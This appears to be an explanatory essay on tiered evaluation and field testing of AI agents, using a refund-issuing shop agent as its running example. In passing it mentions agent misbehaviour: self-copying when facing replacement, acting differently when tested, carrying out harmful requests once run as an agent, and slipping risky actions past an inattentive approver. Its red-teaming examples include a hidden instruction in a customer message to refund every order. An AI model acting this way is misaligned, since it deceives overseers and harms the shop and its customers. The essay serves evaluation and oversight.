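# Tiered evaluation of AI agents and large-scale field testing before deployment

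## Agents, evaluations and what a tiered regime is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment system. An evaluation is a test or set of tests that provides evidence about what an agent can do and how it behaves. A tiered evaluation regime sorts agents into levels and requires stronger evidence at each level before an agent may act more freely or reach more people. The top level would be a field test, a planned study in which ordinary users use the agent in real or realistic conditions, to gather evidence for deciding whether to release it.

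### An agent that issues refunds

An online shop might put an agent in charge of refund requests. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders in the shop's database and issues refunds of up to $200 each through the payment system without human approval. Larger claims go to an employee. Salesforce and Nvidia already offer businesses customer-service products that use agents, as Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*.

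A mistake most obviously harms the shop. The agent may pay for goods that nobody returned, or pay one claim twice. The $200 limit applies to each payment but not to the total, so a hundred wrong refunds can cost $20,000. The agent may also make promises that the shop has to keep. Gabriel and colleagues recall the Air Canada chatbot that wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. A tribunal later held the airline to the offer.

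The agent can also harm customers by rejecting a valid claim or sending someone's home address to the wrong person. Finally, it can harm someone who never wrote to the shop. A fraudster who knows a person's name and order number can write in that person's name, and the agent may then disclose the order or refund it to a card the fraudster controls. The victim may find out weeks later or never, which makes such failures hard to count.

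### Why an agent needs other tests than a chatbot

Researchers and companies disagree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the language model directs its own processes and tool use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a definition that is more useful for testing. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions at its own discretion. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which NIST calls changes to "external state", and excludes ordinary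 chatbots.

The refund agent can make such changes. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about returns, a person still has to act on it before any money is paid, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake has already paid the refund.

An agent's message "your refund is on its way" is much weaker evidence of a refund than the payment log. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's surroundings, from the trace, which is the full record of reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate states. A tester needs both. For example, an agent might pay the right customer the right sum but open four other people's orders while searching for hers, and only the trace would reveal this privacy problem. Government institutes that tested agents together came to the same view. In the UK AI Security Institute's report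 *International joint testing exercise*, they say that assessing the agent's path is as important as assessing the result.

The agent's path matters partly because it has many steps. A refund takes perhaps six: the agent reads the message, identifies the customer, finds the order, checks the returns policy, pays and replies. If it picks the wrong customer at the second step, it can carry out the other five correctly and still pay the wrong person, but a test that graded each step separately would record only one error in six.

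The path also varies between runs, because language models usually choose their words with an element of chance. The same message can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next, so the shop learns very little from a single run. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimated chance that it gets *k* new cases right in a row is (*c*/*n*)^*k*, provided the trials are independent. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent with a 70% success rate, which has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure suits a programmer who can ask for three drafts and keep the best, but a shop needs the second because it has to get every refund decision right.

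To keep trials independent, the tester also has to restore the database and the tools to the same starting state before each one. Otherwise, files or cached data left over from one run can help or hinder the next.

### The model and the agent built on it

An agent consists of a model, which is a trained network, and the model's instructions, tools and permissions. Changing any of these makes a different agent. For example, one shop might connect a rented model to its payment system, while another uses the same model only to draft replies for an employee. A test of the model alone would give both shops the same score, even though only the first shop's agent could lose money overnight.

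Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model's answers are a poor guide to how an agent behaves. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. In their example, the questionnaire states that the company will replace the model tomorrow and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would come across the same fact in one email, among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out what it implied. A questionnaire also usually offers a few answers to choose from, whereas an agent takes a series of small actions, each of which may look harmless, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. The agent's scaffolding also supplies memory and prompts the model to plan, which changes how the model processes the situation.

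The refund agent shows the same gap. A model asked whether it would pay a claimant who cannot prove her identity may well answer no. When the agent handles such a case, it gets a friendly message with a correct order number and an unfamiliar email address. The message is forty-first in the queue, and nobody has told the agent that identity is the issue.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments that point in this direction, though they call the evidence preliminary and the general question open. In these experiments, models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when run inside an agent, even when nobody used a trick to get around their training. Their caution seems right, but the burden of proof should lie with anyone who wants to treat a questionnaire as a test of an agent, because the two situations differ in so many ways.

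Scaffolding varies widely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found one agent that gives its model no tools and another that gives it 35. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold can change which model scores best on some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), while the ranking largely holds on others.

A good result for an agent also doesn't show that its model is good. The refund agent may owe its clean record to a rule in the payment software that blocks every refund to a new card. Another firm that uses the same model without that rule would not have that protection. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare testing a model to running an engine on a test bench, and testing an agent to timing a lap in Formula 1. Both are valid measurements, but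 a faster lap may come from the tyres or the driver. They want evaluators to state what they are comparing, and which parts they hold fixed, before reporting a score.

A regime that grants permission to act should test the complete agent, because that is what receives the permission. Testing the model alone is still useful for finding dangers that carry over into every product built on it, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon, since looking for them once takes less work than repeating the search for each product. Even then, the result is better treated as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because good tools and scaffolding can make it more capable.

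Test results also go out of date. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does not run its tests in commercial agent products because their retry rules and tool handling change between releases, and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. The shop has the same problem whenever its supplier replaces the model or a manager rewrites the instructions. An approval therefore needs an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, users, tools and conditions for which the shop has tested and approved the agent. Tests on English messages about clothing, for example, do not show how well the agent handles German messages about medicines.

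### Scale, tests and gate

A tiered regime sorts agents on a scale, sets tests for each level and uses the results to determine what each agent is permitted to do. The scale may be based on autonomy level (how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving), on a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter tests or safeguards) or on the stakes of the work. Each tier consists of a class of agents or uses, the tests required and the permission that passing gives. The gate is the rule that determines whether an agent moves to the next tier, stays where it is or goes back.

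A shop might define level 2 as the agent proposing refunds for an employee to approve, and level 3 as the agent issuing them alone. This list of levels becomes a regime once the shop adds rules for moving between them. For example, an agent might move up to level 3 only after 1,000 cases at level 2 without a payment to the wrong person, and return to level 2 after the first such payment. The number is a placeholder, but a regime needs some standard and a consequence attached to it, because otherwise no agent can fail.

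Measurements alone do not determine what an agent is allowed to do. Lassiter and Bent collect metrics and benchmarks for five dimensions of "agenticness", including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. Their survey has a different purpose and does not tie scores to permissions, so a developer could score an agent on all five dimensions and still not know whether to release it. El Filali and Bedar outline how to connect measurements to decisions. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and what would be unacceptable, and the evaluators turn this into requirements with thresholds. Repeated runs then produce failure rates, which the organisation uses to decide whether to deploy or block the agent, widen or cut its autonomy, send cases to a person or undo a change.

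As it moved up the tiers, the refund agent would pass through several test settings, ranging from recorded cases to live use. An early one is the sandbox, a monitored environment in which an agent can act without reaching anything outside it. The shop could build one from a database of invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement in which a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision, and the tests may involve real people.

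The shop can try red teaming in its own sandbox, where people or programs try to make the agent fail. A red teamer might write a customer message with a hidden instruction to refund every order on the account. Shadow mode is closer to real work. The agent runs on live cases, but the shop blocks its actions and compares its choices with what the staff did. In a limited release, or canary release, the agent acts for a small share of customers, and the shop keeps a way to roll back the release quickly.

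All of this assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in real use. That may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, because it may change its behaviour when it notices a test. Some models can already recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by the news agency AAP. Such models will soon recognise a sandbox with obviously artificial data, such as one in which every customer is called "Test User".

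### Laws that require evaluation without defining it

Lawmakers tend to require evaluation without specifying how to do it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose reach or abilities could harm society at large, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, but the article doesn't specify a protocol. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, requires big developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including any tiered thresholds, and how they review the results when deciding whether to deploy. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

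El Filali and Bedar read this restraint as deliberate. Evaluation is technical, changes quickly and depends on how each system is put together, so a method written into statute could soon be obsolete. The state of the science supports their view. The institutes in the UK AISI exercise describe agent testing as still developing, and their earlier exercises showed that small changes in method can have a large effect on results. A method written into law a few years ago would probably have been designed for chatbots. NIST has since launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to foster industry-led standards, which may eventually give lawmakers something firmer to cite.

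The developer chooses the test, and often the pass mark too. Both provisions also apply only to the model and the company that made it. The online shop trains no model, so it has no duty under either provision, and neither requires anyone to test the particular combination of instructions, tools and permissions that lets its agent pay out $200 at a time.

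## What the levels measure: autonomy, capability, stakes or evidence

Any rule that covered the refund agent would have to assign it a level, but researchers and companies disagree about what a level should measure. It can measure autonomy, capability, stakes or evidence, meaning how much is known about the agent's behaviour.

Autonomy, capability, stakes and evidence can vary independently. One shop may let a small, cheap model issue refunds alone, while another lets one of the most capable models on the market only draft replies. A shop that sells medicines faces higher stakes than one that sells clothes, even with an identical agent, because an order shown to the wrong person can reveal an illness. Two shops with the same agent and similar customers differ in evidence if one has run 10,000 test cases and the other has run none.

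### Autonomy as the role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the role that an agent leaves to its user, who may be a person or another AI system. It defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer has designed the agent to work without the user's involvement. Autonomy is separate from capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. It is also separate from what the paper calls agency, which depends on the tools that an agent can use. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it does sums in the background all day unsupervised.

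Applied to the shop, their five levels look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | An employee handles the claim and asks the agent to summarise the order |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | An employee and the agent divide up the queue, and the employee rewrites the agent's replies |
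| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but cannot take over directly | The agent works through the queue and asks how generous to be in doubtful cases |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs permission | The agent settles claims and asks for a yes or no where the shop requires one |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | The agent settles every claim |

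Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout. At L3 the agent asks which parts of the literature it should explore further. At L4 it picks the sources and the format itself, and asks the user only to supply a password or confirm its choice. At L5 it delivers the finished report.

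The refund agent is at L4 because a person decides on claims above $200. L4 is broad enough to also cover an agent that needs approval for every refund, since the user can choose which actions require approval. The definition of the user is also awkward here, because Feng and colleagues mean whoever makes the initial request. In the shop, that is arguably the customer, but an employee has the power to approve refunds.

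### Certificates and assisted evaluation

To turn the levels into permissions, Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A third party would issue the certificate, such as a government institute, a company or a nonprofit evaluator like METR.

The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. Both set out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which they hold. But the conclusion of an autonomy case is only that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher. For the refund agent, the shop might have to show that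 the agent stops at every claim above $200, even when a customer splits a $300 claim into two messages.

The issuer then runs its own private tests against those objectives. If the agent passes, the issuer grants the certificate, which stays with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. If it fails, the developer has to submit a revised agent or case. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, though the issuer can speed it up when the change is minor.

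Neither side can work out the level from an ordinary benchmark, because benchmarks measure whether an agent completes tasks, and the same agent can complete them at several levels. Reading the agent's code is cheap but doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help:

1. The tester sets a pass mark *T* and runs the agent on the tasks without any help. An agent that reaches *T* on all of them is at L5.
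2. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks and gives the help typical of L4, which means approving or rejecting what the agent proposes. Each further round adds the help of the next level down.
3. The tester logs all the help given. When the agent reaches *T*, the log determines its level.

Placing an agent at L1 takes five rounds, so a tester can save money by starting at the agent's likely level and moving up or down from there.

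The level depends heavily on the pass mark, *T*. Suppose the refund agent settles 96% of test claims correctly on its own, and 99.5% when a tester approves or rejects its proposals. It is at L5 if *T* is 95%, but at L4 if *T* is 99%.

A more serious problem is that the procedure can assign a level that contradicts the definition. If a developer released a clumsy agent to work entirely alone, the agent would fail the unaided round, need a lot of help in later rounds and receive a low level, even though nobody restrains it in real use. Understating an agent's freedom is dangerous in a certificate that is supposed to limit that freedom. The evaluation measures only how much help an agent needs, so the issuer would still have to check that the agent stops and waits for that help.

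### Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI grade their models by capability to find abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon, and the second if it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers systems that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

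The consequences differ by threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include automatic filters on harmful requests, access controls, red teaming and security against theft of the model. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for problems and have at least one outside expert review its published risk report. Crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

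Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of required controls. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its present safeguards but has dropped them for future models, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers who cross a threshold make a strong argument for safety, and leaves open how they do so. This is more flexible, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

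The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI (2026) kept the framework as its foundation when it added a separate one for legal compliance in May 2026.

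The Critical threshold first became relevant in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. The company tightened the isolation of its test environments, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules.

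OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reports that the company had stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework. It did not conclude that the model had reached the Critical level until September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

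For more than three weeks, OpenAI imposed restrictions because it lacked evidence that Astra was below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) had run into the same difficulty in February, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this doubt, it still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. A capability threshold therefore also needs a rule for doubtful cases, and both companies chose to take extra precautions.

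These thresholds hardly help to place the refund agent, because they describe the most dangerous abilities of its model, while the shop loses money through more ordinary failures, such as confusing two customers with the same surname. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to grading an agent in its setting, because it depends on how heavily people rely on the system and what sensitive assets it can reach. The same model might therefore cross the threshold inside an AI company but stay well below it in a shop. OpenAI has also begun to vary its safeguards by setting. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

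### Stakes and evidence

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, requires more evidence when the stakes are higher. For example, an agent that can initiate refunds needs more assurance than one that summarises public FAQs. The framework has five readiness levels. An agent at Level 0 works only in a sandbox. At Level 1 it can find and summarise information, at Level 2 it can prepare actions for a person to approve, and at Level 3 it can carry out limited actions alone. A Level 4 agent carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring and keeps records from which an auditor can replay its decisions.

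The readiness level combines freedom and evidence, since the steps up to Level 3 mostly give the agent more freedom and the step to Level 4 mostly adds evidence. Sure also scores agents from 0 to 4 on twelve dimensions, including tool safety, human oversight and behaviour after a failure. A control scores 1 if it depends on human review, 2 if the company has documented it, 3 if software enforces it and 4 if the company can also monitor it and prove that it worked. An agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension before it goes into production.

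Sure illustrates the evidence with an invented case in which an agent is asked to pay a supplier $75,000 and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the software must hold it and record who asked, which rule applied and why the payment stopped. The tester then adds the missing approval and runs the request again, and this time the payment should go through. The shop could run the same test with a $260 refund. This would show that the limit works before any money leaves, whereas an ordinary log would only show afterwards that it had failed.

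Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, keep freedom, stakes and evidence apart. Their Profile is a claim that one particular agent works reliably within stated bounds, together with the evidence for it. They write the bounds for a deployment *D* as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

Here *T* is the autonomy tier, and *O* is the domain, which covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the classes of action the agent may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls on the agent, such as spending caps and logs.

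The autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks any action outside set limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.

The action classes contain much of the information about stakes. Hsu and colleagues rank them by how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file is A1, writing to a customer is A7, and moving funds, which they treat as irreversible, is A9. On this ranking alone, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. An autonomy scale would rank the file-reading agent higher because it works without supervision.

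Evidence has its own three levels. At Level 1 the organisation has only described its agent from documents and settings. At Level 2 it has tested the agent itself, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider has run the tests. Each of the four parts of the claim (tier, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

*L* = min(*L*_T, *L*_O, *L*_A, *L*_C)

If an outsider has verified which actions the refund agent can take, but the shop has only asserted its autonomy tier, the headline is Level 1. A failed safety condition, such as an attempt at a prohibited action, blocks the Profile even if the average results are good. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the claim expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change.

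On these scales, the refund agent's place changes in different ways if the shop adds a clerk who must approve every refund:

| Scale | Agent pays up to $200 alone | Clerk must approve every refund |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L4 | L4 |
| Capability thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Depends on the model | The same |
| Readiness (Sure) | Level 3, if software enforces the limits | Level 2 |
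| Autonomy tier (Hsu and colleagues) | T3 | T2, if the clerk reviews properly |
| Action class (Hsu and colleagues) | A9 | A9 |
| Evidence (Hsu and colleagues) | Level 1 once the shop has documented the agent | The same |

### The clerk who always clicks yes

Suppose the clerk approves several hundred refunds a day and has never rejected one. Although the clerk officially decides every case, the agent makes the decisions in practice, and the clerk's approval only delays them slightly.

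Feng and colleagues would keep the agent at L4, because they define autonomy by how an agent is designed. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at that level, and worry that a misaligned agent, one with goals contrary to its user's, could get risky actions past an inattentive approver. But their certificate would not reveal the clerk's habits, because the issuer tests a private copy of the agent with its own helper, who is probably paying attention. Elsewhere in the essay they come close to a different answer. They argue that an agent that can earn money alone and one that can do so after a simple approval pose similar risks, even though the first is at L5 and the second at L4.

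Under CAGE-1 the agent is at readiness Level 2, because the definition requires human approval and the clerk gives it. The records would look in order, with a valid approval for every payment. The human oversight dimension covers whether the approval points are in the right places, and they are. Sure's scoring of controls is stricter. If the clerk is the only safeguard against a wrong payment, that safeguard scores 1 because it depends on human review. A high-risk dimension needs a 3, so the agent would fail even with a diligent clerk.

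The capability thresholds give no answer, because the model is the same whoever clicks.

Hsu and colleagues count an agent as T2 only if the approval log shows that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If people approve by reflex, the agent is at T3, whatever its settings require. This rule draws on research into automation, which has found that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. A shop should therefore expect the clerk's behaviour, and a better agent may make it worse.

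An approval log can be hard to interpret, however. If the agent is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, careful and careless clerks will both approve nearly everything, so a rejection rate near zero doesn't distinguish them. Review time is more informative, because nobody can check an order history in two seconds. The most direct method is what Hsu and colleagues call habituation testing, in which the tester occasionally inserts a wrong proposal, blocks it from taking effect and counts how often the reviewer notices.

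The shop can use this result to estimate how often wrong refunds will go out. If the agent proposes wrong refunds at a rate *e* and the clerk catches a share *c* of them, wrong refunds go out at a rate of *e*(1 − *c*). Suppose the tester plants 50 wrong proposals and the clerk stops two. Then *c* is about 4%, and if the agent makes 20 mistakes in a month, the clerk will on average prevent fewer than one. A software limit of $2,000 a day on total refunds would do more, because it would stop a run of wrong $200 payments after the tenth. Hsu and colleagues say more generally that a T4 agent with well-tested automatic limits may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an unreliable person.

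They also admit that their method is unproven. Nobody has established what approval times or catch rates should separate T2 from T3, or whether reviewers' responses to planted errors predict how they respond to unusual cases in real work. Staff would need protection, since an employer could use the planted errors to punish them.

How an agent is used in practice is a better guide than its design for deciding what it may do, because the harm depends on what happens to a wrong proposal. But a new agent has no approval log, so its first level has to come from its design and should be provisional until the log exists.

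*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who pays for harm. Users would bear most of the liability at the two lowest levels, and it would shift towards developers as users lose control. If courts set the level by how an agent is used in practice, a shop could shift liability to the developer by letting its clerk stop reading the agent's output. Courts would do better to consider how much control the design gave the shop and whether the shop used it. An agent may therefore need separate recorded levels for its design and its use.

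### One number or several

A single level arguably hides these differences. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, "Level 3" means an agent that regularly consults its user, while in Sure's it means one that acts alone within limits. As an assurance level in a Profile, it means that an outsider has tested the agent, and does not measure autonomy. Autonomy is also only one of the five dimensions that Lassiter and Bent distinguish. Another is learning and adaptation. A refund agent that changes its behaviour after each case needs different tests from one that doesn't, even if both leave the same role to the clerk.

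The argument for using levels anyway is that courts and regulators need a cutoff. Interface points to British law on automated vehicles, which uses levels of autonomy to settle when responsibility passes from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer. Bank supervisors also could not read twelve scores for every agent and compare them across banks. At one American bank, BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents, according to Hsu and colleagues, and each bank describes its agents in its own terms.

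Hsu and colleagues' minimum rule is a reasonable compromise for evidence because it prevents strong evidence about one part of the claim from hiding weak evidence about another. The rule works because all four parts use the same three levels. Autonomy and stakes have no common unit, so nobody can say how many steps of autonomy equal one step of reversibility. Averaging the two could give the unsupervised file reader and the one-click bank transfer the same score.

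Regulators can avoid this by keeping the measurements separate and simplifying the decision. A rule might require outside testing for any agent that moves money without effective human review. It would cover both the refund agent and the version with a clerk who always clicks yes. People would have to remember only one number, the level of evidence required. Such a rule depends on different people classifying the same agent in the same way. Hsu and colleagues' first test of their own scheme is that two institutions should be able to describe the same deployment in the same words.

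## Test settings from replay to limited release, and the gates between them

A rule that requires outside testing before an agent moves money also has to specify where the testing happens. A shop can test its refund agent on last year's messages, in a sandbox with invented customers, or on real customers who expect real refunds. Testers usually use these settings in roughly that order, because both the realism and the potential harm from a failure increase.

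### What is real in each setting

| Setting | What is real | What the tester fakes or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past messages and the decisions that staff made | The tools, which return recorded answers |
| Simulation and sandboxed tools | The agent's choices | Customers, orders and payments |
| Red teaming | The attackers' effort | Usually the accounts and the money |
| Shadow mode | Today's messages and orders | The agent's actions |
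| Limited release | Everything, for a small share of customers | Nothing |

Replay is the quickest test to repeat. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping a pack of known failures and near misses and running it after every change to the model, its memory or its tools. The shop's pack might include a claim it once paid twice. The tester freezes as much as possible, such as tool versions and search results, so that a new failure can be traced to the change that caused it.

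Replay is good at catching old mistakes that come back, but the shop learns little from it about new ones. A recording also can't respond to the agent. If the agent asks for a photo of the damage and the employee never did, the recording has no reply from the customer, so the test has to stop there or use an invented one.

The tester also needs to know what a correct run looks like. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the same request can have many acceptable answers, so a test that compares the agent's wording with last year's reply would fail good runs. The shop can instead check that the right person received the right amount, only once, and that the agent didn't open anyone else's order.

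Simulation and sandboxed tools let the agent take actions that aren't in the recording. The tester builds what Qi and colleagues call a mock world, with synthetic emails, documents and websites, and plants private data in it to see whether the agent leaks any. In some sandboxes a language model simulates the tools by making up plausible responses, so the tester doesn't have to build a copy of each one. The shop can create as many rare cases as it likes, such as two customers with the same name and address, and see whether the agent tries to pay the wrong one, with no real money at risk.

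Qi and colleagues suggest running two sandboxes. One tests whether the agent attempts unsafe actions on its own, and the other tests whether someone can get it to bypass the software that enforces the rules. Separating them is useful because the two problems need different fixes. An agent that tries to pay $400 needs better instructions or a better model, but if the payment system lets the $400 through, its limit needs fixing.

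A simulation can't show how often rare cases occur, since the tester decides how many to include. Nobody knows when a simulation has covered enough, either. Programmers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have run, but Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for agents. They also cite research finding that only 7–8% of tests in the open-source agent projects studied concerned security, privacy, speed and similar requirements. A shop that tested in the same proportions would mostly learn whether its agent can complete tasks such as issuing a refund.

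Red teaming adds attackers to the test. Qi and colleagues recommend automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth, with a written record of what the attackers knew, which tools they could use, whether they were free to deceive staff, and what counted as success. Without that record, an attack success rate of 1% means little, because it could result from a robust agent or from attackers who made little effort. Even a rate of zero applies only to the attackers who took part, and fraudsters will keep trying new approaches after the test ends.

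Shadow mode uses real customers instead of invented ones, while staff still handle every claim. The shop learns how many messages are unlike anything in its tests and how often the agent and the staff disagree. Some disagreements will be staff mistakes, so someone has to review them before counting them against the agent.

However, the customer only sees what the employee does. If the employee pays at once and the agent would have asked for a receipt, the shop never learns how the customer would have answered, or whether the agent would have handled the answer well. Shadow mode therefore tests the agent's first action in a conversation much better than its later ones.

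It also exposes real personal data, even though the agent cannot act. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) searched the logs of 45 sessions in which a developer worked with a coding agent, and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. The agent had repeated secrets in its own messages and passed them into commands. An organization that logs every step for testing should remove such data before storing the log.

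A limited release is the first setting in which the agent acts, so the shop can see whether customers accept its decisions, whether they write back angrily and whether payments arrive. Qi and colleagues pair the release with automatic triggers for rollback, such as a jump in rule violations or an unusual pattern of tool calls. Rollback restores the previous software, but it doesn't recover lost money or undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. A short release also misses slow harms, such as a fraud that the victim discovers on next month's card statement, and a small one may contain no rare failures.

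### Release gates as rules

To work as a rule, a gate has to name the evidence, the threshold, the person or program that applies it and the consequence of failing. "The agent should perform well in shadow mode" does none of this. Qi and colleagues propose three tiers of release gate, which the shop could fill in as follows:

| Gate | Setting | Required result | Possible rule for the refund agent |
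|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Replay of known incidents and of runs that went right | No top-priority failure returns and no step breaks a policy | The agent handles all 300 cases in the pack correctly |
| Tier 1 | Simulation, sandbox and red teaming | Catastrophic events and successful attacks stay below set limits, with no serious leak | Fewer than 5 of 5,000 hard cases end in a large loss, and none reveals an address |
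| Tier 2 | Shadow mode or a small share of live traffic | Anomalies stay rare, and a violation triggers automatic rollback | One payment to the wrong person returns the agent to drafting |

The catastrophic event rate is the share of whole runs that end in unacceptable harm, while the constraint violation rate is the share of single steps that break a hard rule. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims in six steps each and pays every one correctly, but opens a stranger's order three times. Its catastrophic event rate is zero and its violation rate is 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%. The agent still fails, because Qi and colleagues want practically zero violations that breach permissions.

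An agent must stay within the limits before its usefulness is considered. One that settles 99% of claims but leaks an address fails Tier 1, while one that settles 94% without a leak can pass. The shop then improves speed, cost and success within the limits. Under a weighted average, the agent that leaked the address could score higher, because enough quick refunds could make up for the leak.

Qi and colleagues give 0.1% as a common rule of thumb for catastrophic events in safety-critical work. The figure applies to a set of deliberately dangerous scenarios, so it doesn't imply that a shop with 20,000 ordinary claims a month will have 20 catastrophes, or that it will have fewer.

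Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose a longer sequence for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, where a wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place:

1. R1 is a benchmark that includes questions the data cannot answer, such as a request to map a flood hidden under cloud.
2. R2 replays past emergencies, using the images available at the time, and compares the agent's maps with those that analysts delivered.
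3. R3 is shadow mode during live emergencies.
4. At R4 the agent's maps enter the normal quality control, where people can reject them.
5. At R5 the agent works alone, but only on subtasks with minor consequences, and loses this freedom if its performance drifts.

Each emergency service would set its own thresholds. For R2, the service would use the tolerance it already applies to maps made by people, so it wouldn't need to invent a standard for AI. The shop could also base its threshold on human performance if it knows how often its staff pay the wrong amount.

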